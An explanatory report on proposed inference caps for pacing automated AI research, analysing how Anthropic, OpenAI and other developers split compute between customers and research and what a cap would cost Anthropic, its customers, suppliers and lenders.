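# Commercial demand for AI inference and the case against inference caps

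## What an inference cap limits

An inference cap is a limit, set by law or agreement, on how much computing power an AI company may use to run its AI models. Some people who expect AI to take over most AI research want to slow that research down, and limiting the computing power behind it is one way to do so. But the same chips also run models for paying customers. A cap could deprive businesses and consumers of a service they rely on, and give AI companies and the cloud firms that rent chips to them a reason to fight it.

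### Training, inference and research

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights by running the model on huge amounts of text and other data and adjusting them little by little until the output improves. Inference means running a trained model to get output, such as a chat reply or a program written by an agent (a model that works through a long task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor). Both training and inference use computing power, called compute, which companies measure in chips, chip-hours or money. Because companies own several kinds of chip, analysts often convert their totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

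External inference, which serves customers, is only part of the total. Companies also run models for their own use, and Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, classify evaluations, coding agents and the practice attempts of reinforcement learning as internal inference. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training then shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. Each attempt is technically inference, because chips are running a model to produce output, but its whole purpose is to train a better model. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord had already drawn attention to this split in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), where he argued that the consequences of growing inference depend crucially on whether it improves models in outside use or feeds a training programme inside the lab.

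Capabilities research, the work that makes models more capable, straddles training and inference. Larsen and Dean include experiments on algorithms and data, the generation and filtering of data, the training of stronger models, and any internal inference that supports these. An imaginary company with 100 units of compute shows how the categories cross. (A real company would also have safety research, monitoring for misuse and some idle chips.)

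| | Capabilities research | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and experiments | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Inference | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

This company uses most of its compute, 60 units, for inference, but only 30 of those units serve customers. Assuming that all inference serves customers would overstate the customers' share by a factor of two.

### Why research agents make inference a target

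Some proposals to restrain AI by limiting compute apply to training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Under the proposal, an international agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require runs above 10²² to be declared and approved. Such thresholds restrict the creation of new models but do not limit how many copies of an existing model a company can use for research.

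That gap matters more as models become useful researchers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2025 workshop at which participants reported that the leading companies already used their best models to build better ones, often before releasing them to the public. One company employee had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have built alone. By August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, judged that the trend toward full automation had empirical support. It cited a simple forecast by the evaluation group METR in which AI performs more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. A month earlier, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways of "pacing", or deliberately slowing, automated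 AI research.

When an AI agent designs an experiment or fixes a training bug, it does so through inference. A company can therefore enlarge its AI research staff by assigning more chips instead of hiring, and the size of that staff is roughly the compute assigned to it divided by the compute each agent needs. The staff can be very large, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and projects many millions of copies within a few years.

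Forethought allows that early AI systems might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Compute per agent also matters. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the compute an agent can use changes the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A company under a cap would have to run fewer agents or give each of them less compute.

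The interest in limiting these agents stems from the idea of an intelligence explosion, a phrase the early computer scientist I. J. Good used in 1964 for what would follow the first machine smarter than people. AI improves AI, the improved AI does the next round of research faster, and so on. Forethought asks whether better software could make this happen without new chips, and illustrates the answer with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress fizzles out. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it arrives in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes less time than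 the one before.

Progress accelerates if each doubling of software takes less than twice the research effort of the last, and slows if it takes more. Forethought measures this with r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. Historical data suggested that r is perhaps 1 to 4, but researchers' supply of chips was growing during that period. With chips held constant, Forethought lowers its estimate to between 0.5 and 2, which means progress could either accelerate or slow.

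There are good reasons to doubt the faster one. New ideas need testing, tests use chips, and training a new model can take months. In a model from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of compute raises the pace of progress to at most about 30 times today's. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds that two research teams may do the same work, and a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. Toner and colleagues found that their participants did not agree on whether AI progress would accelerate or plateau, but broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and worth preparing for.

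These doubts also affect what a cap should cover. If ideas are plentiful and experiments are scarce, a cap on research inference alone could miss the most important input, which is compute for experiments. Cutting that compute would slow research directly, while halving the number of agents from a million may change little.

### Four limits on one company

A broad cap, the bluntest kind, limits all inference, whoever it serves. It is best treated as a hypothetical, since the main pacing proposals of 2026 are meant to limit research and spare customers. Suppose the imaginary company now uses 60 units of inference, 30 for customers and 30 for research, and the law caps it at 40. The company can choose where to cut the other 20. It can keep customers at 30 and cut research to 10, or keep research at 30 and cut customers to 10. Customers are certain to lose inference only if the cap is below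 the amount they use, but companies that value research highly might cut customers first.

An inference cap would still let the company move the 20 freed units into training and experiments, which would then grow from 40 units to 60. If the whole cut came from customers' share, research would get 90 of the 100 units, up from 70. A law meant to slow research could therefore increase the computing power available for it, unless the law also limited training.

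A research cap limits the inference used for AI research but not the inference that serves customers. The versions now under discussion also cover training and experiments, which closes the route just described. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives a cap of 10% of compute as an example. Larsen and Dean consider 15%, and roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. At 15%, the imaginary company would have to move 55 of its 70 research units to other uses. If customers bought all 55, the compute serving them would rise from 30 units to 85. In Larsen and Dean's example, research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, and the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

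It is hard to define what counts as research. A company under a cap has a strong incentive to relabel its work, and Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that slows progress even when companies do this. They note that a very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work, would pass all their tests. They prefer a narrower one because it leaves room for safety research and outside access to models, but they would rather count a harmless activity as capabilities work than miss a harmful one. Such a rule would probably put some ordinary product development under the cap.

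A customer floor pursues the same goal by requiring that at least a stated share of compute serve outside customers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests 70% as an example. The imaginary company would have to raise external inference from 30 units to 70, and research, safety work and everything else would share the remaining 30. An auditor would have to establish who received the output, which looks easier than judging whether a piece of internal work advances capabilities. But if customers wanted only 50 units at current prices, the company would have to lower its prices or shut down chips until outside customers' share reached 70%.

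The fourth kind of limit applies to chips regardless of their use. A government could restrict their production or sale, or forbid new data centers. If the imaginary company had only 60 units, it could keep 30 for customers and use the other 30 for research, or keep research near its present size and drop most of its customers. Like a broad cap, the rule leaves that choice to the company. IFP criticises a proposed ban on AI data centers because it would prevent other uses of new computing capacity as well as slow AI research. A freeze on new chips would also leave the company with its 100 units, 70 of them in research. If Forethought is right about software, an explosion that needs no additional hardware could go ahead on those 70.

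### When a cap binds, and what it leaves over

A cap binds when it makes a company use less inference than it otherwise would. A limit of 80 units on inference would not affect the imaginary company today, because it uses 60. If its inference doubled to 120 units as it bought more chips, the same limit would force it to cut 40. A cap set well above present use therefore has no effect at first and restricts the company only once its use grows past the limit, when customers may depend on the service more.

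Whether the limit is an amount or a percentage also matters. If a company has 100 units of computing capacity, a 15 percent cap permits 15 units for research. If the company quadruples its chips, the same percentage permits 60 units, nearly as much as it used for research before the cap. More efficient software loosens the limit further. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of running models doubled about every six months, and at that rate 15 units would support four times as many agents after a year. A research cap can therefore constrain a company every day while the number of AI researchers it runs keeps rising. The AI Futures Project concedes that any constant percentage has a related fault, because most of the delay comes at relatively low capability levels. The group would rather have the delay late in an intelligence explosion, when the danger is greater.

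A broad cap reduces total inference, and with it the capacity a company could turn to research, but it also affects customers if it is tight enough or if the company decides that they should bear the cut. The obvious remedy is to exempt customer use. An exemption removes much of the commercial cost and probably much of the opposition, but it leaves the company with a large reserve of commercial capacity that it could move to research. Under a 15% research cap, the imaginary company would have 85 units outside research, and moving 15 of them back would double what its researchers have. Writing about international agreements, the AI Futures Project calls compute kept out of capabilities research "dry tinder", since it could feed a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolved. The reserve also matters while an agreement holds. Lifland observes that the way to defeat almost any pacing rule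 is to do the forbidden work on compute that the auditors do not effectively monitor, so even the exempt chips need watching.

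## How Anthropic and OpenAI divide their compute

Serving customers accounted for less than a third of compute spending at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in the first half of 2026. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, it accounted for about half in 2025. Anthropic is therefore an exception to the common claim that serving customers takes most AI compute, and a growing share of it. If that claim held for the leading companies, a broad cap would fall mainly on paying customers, while a research cap would restrict only a small part of what the chips do. The often repeated figure of two-thirds is a forecast of inference's share of compute across the whole industry, where most chips are probably used by neither company nor their closest rivals.

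### Anthropic's bill

On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company has to publish before it sells shares on a US exchange. In the six months to June 30, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on "compute and infrastructure" and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of the compute money went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. The total is an expense from Anthropic's accounts, but the share spent on serving customers is an estimate, so "less than a third" is a rough upper limit.

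A third of the compute bill is just under $3 billion, so each dollar of compute used for customers brought in more than five dollars of revenue. Customers paid 1.8 times the whole compute bill, including research.

It is easy to mistake research spending for research compute. The trade magazine R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development at $9.74 billion for the same six months. That is more than the entire compute bill, so it must include salaries and other costs. OpenAI's numbers hold the same trap. It had $19 billion of research and development expenses in 2025, but only about $8 billion of that paid for compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates how much computing power exists and who uses it.)

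The customers' share of Anthropic's compute does not seem to have been growing either. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference, which gives customers 40%. The news site The Information reported the first number. Epoch calculated the second from a reported gross margin of 40%, which is the share of revenue left after paying the cost of serving customers. Revenue was $4.5 billion, so serving customers cost the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. The two numbers add up to $6.8 billion, which is also what Anthropic reportedly paid for cloud compute that year.

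Still, a drop from 40% to under a third is weak evidence of a trend. The 2025 numbers come from press reports of a year-end projection, while the 2026 numbers come from a filing. The drop also implies that revenue per dollar of inference rose from about $1.70 to more than $5. More efficient models or a different way of assigning costs could explain some of that increase. The growth in research spending is more certain. Research took more than half of the 2026 bill, or at least $4.5 billion, so Anthropic spent more on research compute in six months than in all of 2025.

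The reported split covers spending only through the end of June. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor profile that draws on the filing, puts compute and infrastructure spending at $9.863 billion for July to September, more than in the previous six months combined. Revenue grew at almost the same rate, to $16.956 billion for the quarter. If serving customers took as much compute spending per dollar of revenue as before, it would again account for less than a third of compute spending.

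But customers may have taken more. Anthropic had an operating loss that quarter and attributed it mainly to a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of compute rented short-term. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that such compute costs significantly more than chips under its multi-year contracts. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) links Anthropic's search for more compute to rapidly growing demand for its models. The $5.0 billion is about half of the quarter's compute bill, so if all the short-term chips served customers, customers accounted for at least that share of the spending. If the chips went to research, the customers' share may have been lower than in the spring. The accounts for the first half don't show how the chips were used.

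### OpenAI's even split

At OpenAI, the share of compute spent on serving customers did grow. Epoch AI earlier estimated that in 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on research compute and about $2 billion on inference for users. In 2025 it spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute, split roughly evenly between research and inference. Most of the 2024 research spending went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produce a finished model, a pattern Epoch AI also finds at other companies.

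| Company and period | Compute spending | Research and training | Serving customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $7bn | about $5bn | about $2bn | about 29% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3bn | about $8bn | about $8bn | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8bn | $4.1bn | about $2.7bn | about 40% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $8.9bn | more than half | under $3bn | less than a third |

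The rows are harder to compare than they look because Anthropic's compute bill includes inference that OpenAI's leaves out. Both companies sell access to their models directly and through cloud firms. Anthropic pays for the chips used for the cloud firms' sales and books all the revenue from them. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models and did not pay for the chips.

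Epoch AI suggests, as a high estimate, that the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models was about 25% of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. If OpenAI had 100 units in 2025, with 50 for customers, adding Microsoft's 25 would bring the customer share to 75 out of 125, or 60%. So by Anthropic's way of counting, OpenAI may already have been using most of its compute for customers. Epoch also points out that a developer may not have operational control over chips run by a cloud firm, and so could not switch them to research.

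Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The figure does not separate compute for customers from compute for research. If the split stayed even, research compute would rise from about $8 billion to $25 billion. Customers would have to take 84% of the budget for research spending to stay at its 2025 level. Research spending could therefore double in a year even if customers' share of the budget rose.

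### Anthropic's snapshot of one week

A company's accounts show what it paid for compute but not which kinds of research used it. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published on September 17, 2026, partly fills this gap. It proposes that AI companies report what share of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how compute is allocated. It also gives Anthropic's own results.

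Anthropic's third measurement covered its compute use between July 13 and July 20. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and AI-driven research and development used about 12% of that same compute. If research used two-thirds of Anthropic's total compute that week, safety work used about 4% of the total and AI-driven research about 8%.

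Anthropic warned against reading the safety figure as a measure of effort. It explained that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. A safety team could double in size and barely change the percentage. The figures also cover only one week, and the start or end of a single large training run could change every share.

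The 12% looks small beside the share of Anthropic's AI research and development work that Claude led, which was about 26% by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. To measure this share, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the result on Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the measured work involved at least collaboration between people and AI, and none was fully autonomous.

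A share of tasks may differ from a share of compute. An agent that spends an hour fixing a data pipeline uses very few chips to complete a task, while a training run that a person starts may use thousands of chips for weeks. The 26% also depends on a Claude model's judgement of Claude's contribution. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such numbers, and expects the numbers to change if companies coordinate on pacing.

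The compute figure is the more useful of the two for designing a cap. A rule that covered only AI-driven research would have applied to about an eighth of Anthropic's research compute in July, which supports the worry that a limit on research agents would not cover the experiments. But Claude's share of the work grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so the July percentage may already be out of date.

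### Who uses the rest of the world's chips

Epoch AI tracks the compute of five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Its estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents, have wide margins of error.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
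| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million by then, although some were not yet installed, and Google and Amazon make their own AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half.

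Google's use of its compute shows where much of the rest goes. Its finance chief said about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025 and the other half to its own uses. The cloud half includes chips rented to outside firms, including Anthropic, and most of the work of running Gemini models for businesses. The internal half runs advertising, search, translation, maps and self-driving cars, as well as research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind and its models used between a third and two-thirds of the total.

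Epoch infers from Alphabet's spending on shared AI research that DeepMind used roughly 1 million H100-equivalents for research and development at the end of 2025. That would be more than 60% of DeepMind's total compute, for which the median estimate is 1.58 million. The inference has several uncertain steps (part of the spending went to salaries, data and philanthropy), so it is weak evidence on its own. The implied split is closer to Anthropic's than to the common claim.

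At Meta, the largest competing use is recommendation. The company trains large models to choose which posts and advertisements each person sees, and runs them trillions of times a day. Some industry commentators estimated in mid-2025 that these systems took 50% to 60% of Meta's chips. Epoch AI estimates the share of Meta's AI lab at about half, with a range from 33% to 80%, but calls this estimate "vibe-sy" because Meta publishes no breakdown.

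A cap on all AI inference would therefore apply to social media feeds, advertising and the models of firms that rent cloud chips. Almost none of this is research on frontier AI. A cap on only the leading developers would exempt these uses, but it would also exempt more than half of the chips that could run research agents.

### Where the two-thirds figure comes from

The consultancy Deloitte forecast in late 2025 that inference would make up about two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, up from half in 2025 and a third in 2023. The forecast divides the whole industry's compute by type of work, so it does not show how much of a leading developer's compute serves customers, although people often cite it as if it did.

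Deloitte's forecast and Anthropic's accounts could both be right. In a hypothetical world with 100 chips, suppose the leading developers use 40, with 15 serving customers and 25 doing research. Ten of the research chips run models, for example to generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning, and the other 15 train them. Everyone else has 60 chips and uses 42 for inference, mostly to recommend videos, rank search results and run smaller models. Inference then takes 67 of the 100 chips (15 + 10 + 42), even though the leading developers use only 15 of their 40 chips, or 38%, to serve customers.

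These numbers are invented, but they show how far apart the two shares can be. Part of the gap comes from internal inference, which counts as inference when compute is divided by type of work but as research in a company's accounts. Neither Anthropic's accounts nor the estimates for OpenAI separate training from inference within research, so Anthropic may well use most of its chips for inference. But its accounts contradict the further assumption that this inference serves customers.

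The shares for individual companies also rest on better evidence than the share for the whole industry. Anthropic's total comes from a filing with a regulator, and OpenAI's split comes from reported spending. An industry share has to include Google and Meta, and even Epoch, which has studied their chips closely, can only estimate their labs' use in ranges that span a factor of two or more. The industry figure is a useful rough guide to what kind of chips buyers will want, but a poor basis for deciding whom an inference cap would hurt.

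### Money against chips

Most of the splits above are in dollars, but a cap would probably limit chips or chip-hours, which can be split very differently. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 42% as much on cloud compute as OpenAI did. But at the end of the year it had about three-quarters as much power capacity, as OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors, and 68% as much computing capacity, by Epoch AI's median estimates. Epoch AI offers several explanations, including that Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year and that it uses many cheaper chips designed by Google and Amazon. The power figure is OpenAI's claim about a rival, which is a reason to give it less weight than a disclosure by Anthropic.

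A single company can also pay different prices for its compute. Anthropic's short-term compute cost significantly more than its long-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose a company spends $5 billion on long-term chips for research and $5 billion on short-term chips for customers, and the short-term chips cost twice as much per hour. Research gets two-thirds of the chip-hours. If the company uses the short-term chips for research and the long-term chips for customers instead, customers get two-thirds. An auditor who relied on the accounts would see an even split in both cases.

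Compute use at Google's lab is even harder to measure by spending, because Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud firm's profit margin on them. Epoch thinks the chips could cost Google less than half of what others pay to rent comparable Nvidia chips. An industry-wide share based on spending would therefore give a Google chip less weight than an equally powerful chip rented by OpenAI.

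### How fast the totals are growing

The same caution applies to growth. OpenAI's compute spending rose 2.4 times in 2025, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, while Epoch's estimate of its capacity rose about 4.5 times, from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million. Part of the gap arises because spending covers the whole year, while the capacity estimate is for its last day. Newer chips also do more computation per unit of electricity. OpenAI's power use roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Its computing capacity grew about 17 times over the same two years.

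Anthropic's spending has caught up quickly. It paid $2.5 billion for cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. According to Sacra, its compute and infrastructure expense was $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than four times the $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. At that pace, a percentage measured in the first half of 2026 comes from a much smaller company than the one a cap would apply to in 2027.

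The leading developers are also growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and Epoch AI expects they may hold a much larger share of that supply within a few years. If they do, the industry's division of compute would depend more on how they split their chips between customers and research. Their growth would also depend more on global chip production, which could slow it. A developer that can no longer get new chips fast enough can still expand its research by using chips that had been serving customers.

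## What a broad cap would cost: Anthropic's contracts and customers

If a broad cap had cut the compute serving Anthropic's customers by a fifth in the first half of 2026, the company could have lost up to $3.3 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue. The cut would have freed at most $0.6 billion worth of compute, about 7% of what the company used. Anthropic might not have saved that money, because it must pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not it uses it.

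### What Anthropic has to pay

Anthropic runs Claude mostly on chips that other companies own, and reserves them years ahead. Its purchase and lease obligations totaled $900.9 billion as of the November 10 version of its filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Earlier totals were lower. Forlini (2026) reported up to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and Downing both reported about $800 billion.

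Part of the difference comes from what each total includes. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. The obligations were also growing, and Rijo reports that the commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first filing and its amendment.

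Most of this money is due years from now, so the headline total overstates the immediate danger. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. But even the first year's payments are more than Anthropic would earn at its current rate. In the third quarter of 2026 it had $17.0 billion of revenue and spent $9.9 billion on compute. Four such quarters would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion it owes. After that first year, the payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue has to grow to cover these payments, and a cap would limit that growth.

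Anthropic must pay a large part of the total even if it leaves the chips idle. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $121.3 billion in such commitments to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Together these are about 31% of the latest total, and other contracts may have similar terms. But Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity. If a cap took effect before a data center was finished, Anthropic and the cloud company could agree to stop building it. If the cap came later, Anthropic would still owe rent on chips it could not use to serve customers.

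Some contracts are easier to leave. According to Inter Capital's investor profile *Meet the father of Claude*, SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. On those terms, Anthropic could end a commitment of up to $45 billion by paying less than $4 billion for the notice period. The deal has probably grown since then. Kahn counts at least $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI division together, and subtracting Sean's figures for the other three leaves more than $110 billion for SpaceX. A larger contract may have stricter exit terms.

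Anthropic would probably still have to pay Google under a cap on inference. Courts sometimes release a company from a contract when a change in the law defeats the contract's purpose, but a cap would not forbid the payments, and Anthropic could still train models on Google's chips. If a court did release Anthropic, Google would bear the loss instead.

### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have committed to far less in return. About $13.1 billion of the first half's revenue, or 80%, came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its revenue as "primarily consumption-based". As of June 2026, customers had signed for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which is less than two months of revenue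 at the third quarter's pace.

Anthropic has tried to narrow the gap by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Under a cap, Anthropic might no longer be allowed to provide the service it promised in those contracts. It would probably serve those customers first, so the cut would fall mainly on customers without contracts, who can most easily take their business elsewhere.

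At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the risk of buying capacity before knowing the demand for it. The company could lose customers to competitors if it buys too little, and it may not have the revenue to pay if it buys too much. He said that Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to exceed about nine times in ten. That plan protects the company against weak demand but does not help if demand is strong and the law forbids Anthropic to meet it.

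### A cut of one-fifth, step by step

Press reports on the filing give both the revenue and the cost of serving customers for the first half of 2026, which makes it the best period for a worked example. If serving customers took a full third of the compute bill, or just under $3 billion, Anthropic earned about $5.50 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving compute. Kahn gives a more direct figure, reporting that the output Anthropic sold cost $2.4 billion to produce. That is 27% of the compute bill, and it raises the revenue per dollar to about $6.80.

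If a cap had removed a fifth of Anthropic's serving compute during the half-year, with prices and customer mix unchanged, revenue would have fallen by a fifth, or $3.3 billion. Returning the unused chips could have saved up to $0.6 billion. The operating loss, which was actually $0.7 billion, would have grown to $3.4 billion with the full saving, or $4.0 billion if Anthropic had to keep paying for the chips. At the third quarter's rate, the lost revenue would come to $13.6 billion a year.

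Anthropic would have good reason to cut elsewhere. It could free the same $0.6 billion of compute by reducing everything except serving customers by a tenth, without losing any sales right away. A broad cap allows this as long as Anthropic has enough research inference to cut. But Anthropic also sees research as the source of its future sales. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this might give up some customers to protect its research agents.

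Whether Anthropic could absorb the loss depends on how much of its revenue already goes to compute. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) gives the share for the second and third quarters. Subtracting the second-quarter figures from the half-year totals gives an estimate for the first quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
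|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7bn | about $3.4bn | about 72% | about $1.40 |
| April to June | $11.6bn | about $5.5bn | 48% | just over $2 |
| July to September | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | 58% | $1.72 |

If Anthropic had lost a fifth of its third-quarter revenue and still paid its whole compute bill, compute would have cost 73% of the remaining revenue. The share was about the same in the first quarter, which the company got through without trouble. But revenue was then more than doubling every three months, so investors could expect the share to fall, which they could not expect under a cap.

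Anthropic also has a lot of money in the bank. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. Then, on November 18, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would sell 956 million new shares at $83 each, which comes to $79 billion before fees. The two amounts together would cover roughly the first two years of its compute obligations even if it sold nothing at all. (The enormous net losses in the news, $80.7 billion for the first half and $23.3 billion for the third quarter, are a poor guide to how fast this money is going. Mowshowitz explains the first-half loss as an accounting effect: Anthropic's stock rose, and the company had to revalue notes that investors could exchange for shares. Its cash flow in that half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion.)

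A 20% cut in service to customers would therefore not bankrupt Anthropic soon, but lower sales could make it harder to raise the next round of funding while its payments keep growing. Buyers of the new shares would bear part of the loss and have little say in Anthropic's response, because a special share gives the founders' company 50.1% of most votes.

### Lenders and suppliers

Several of Anthropic's chip suppliers also lend it money or guarantee its debts, so a fall in Anthropic's sales would hurt them too. For example, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are funding a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom would be paid for the chips upfront, but Dina reports that it has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion lease if Anthropic defaults.

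Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter series based on the filings of Anthropic's suppliers, describes another such arrangement. A company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic owes about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. The series also lists a twenty-year lease on a data center in Kentucky that will draw about 401 megawatts, enough for a small city. The data center's owner, TeraWulf, is much smaller than Google and would find it harder to replace such a tenant.

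Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these notes help pay the rent on chips, and that the interest compounds instead of being payable in cash. This helps a growing company, which can pay later out of higher revenue, but it is dangerous if growth stops, because the debt keeps rising regardless of sales. A $10 billion loan at 9%, for example, becomes a debt of $15.4 billion after five years.

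Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to the same article. A cap could therefore cost Anthropic sales and, if it missed a target as a result, funding from Google. Amazon's credit facility depends on Amazon delivering chips on time, so lower sales would not close it directly.

These amounts may overlap, so adding them together could count some chips more than once. They are also weak evidence of how likely a default is, and Anthropic's cash and the proceeds of the share sale give its lenders protection. But the guarantees give the banks and Broadcom an interest in the rules, because a cap that applies to neither could cost them billions of dollars. If Anthropic simply rented chips by the month, the losses from a cap would fall mostly on Anthropic.

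### Higher prices and the least useful work

If demand for Claude exceeds the cap, Anthropic can raise its prices until demand falls to the permitted amount. The customers who value Claude least would stop buying, and the rest would pay more. The $3.3 billion estimate instead assumes that Anthropic loses average customers and charges the rest the same as before, which is less likely.

How much this helps depends on how strongly customers react to prices. Economists measure the reaction by elasticity, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 2, a 10% price rise reduces use by 20%. Anthropic then sells 80% as much at 110% of the old price, so its revenue falls to 88% of what it was. The table applies this calculation to the first half of 2026 for several elasticities, treating demand as a straight line, which is crude for changes this large.

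| Elasticity | Price rise needed | Change in Anthropic's revenue | Extra that remaining use costs customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | −$2.6bn | $0.7bn |
| 2 | 10% | −$2.0bn | $1.3bn |
| 1 | 20% | −$0.7bn | $2.6bn |
| 0.5 | 40% | +$2.0bn | $5.2bn |

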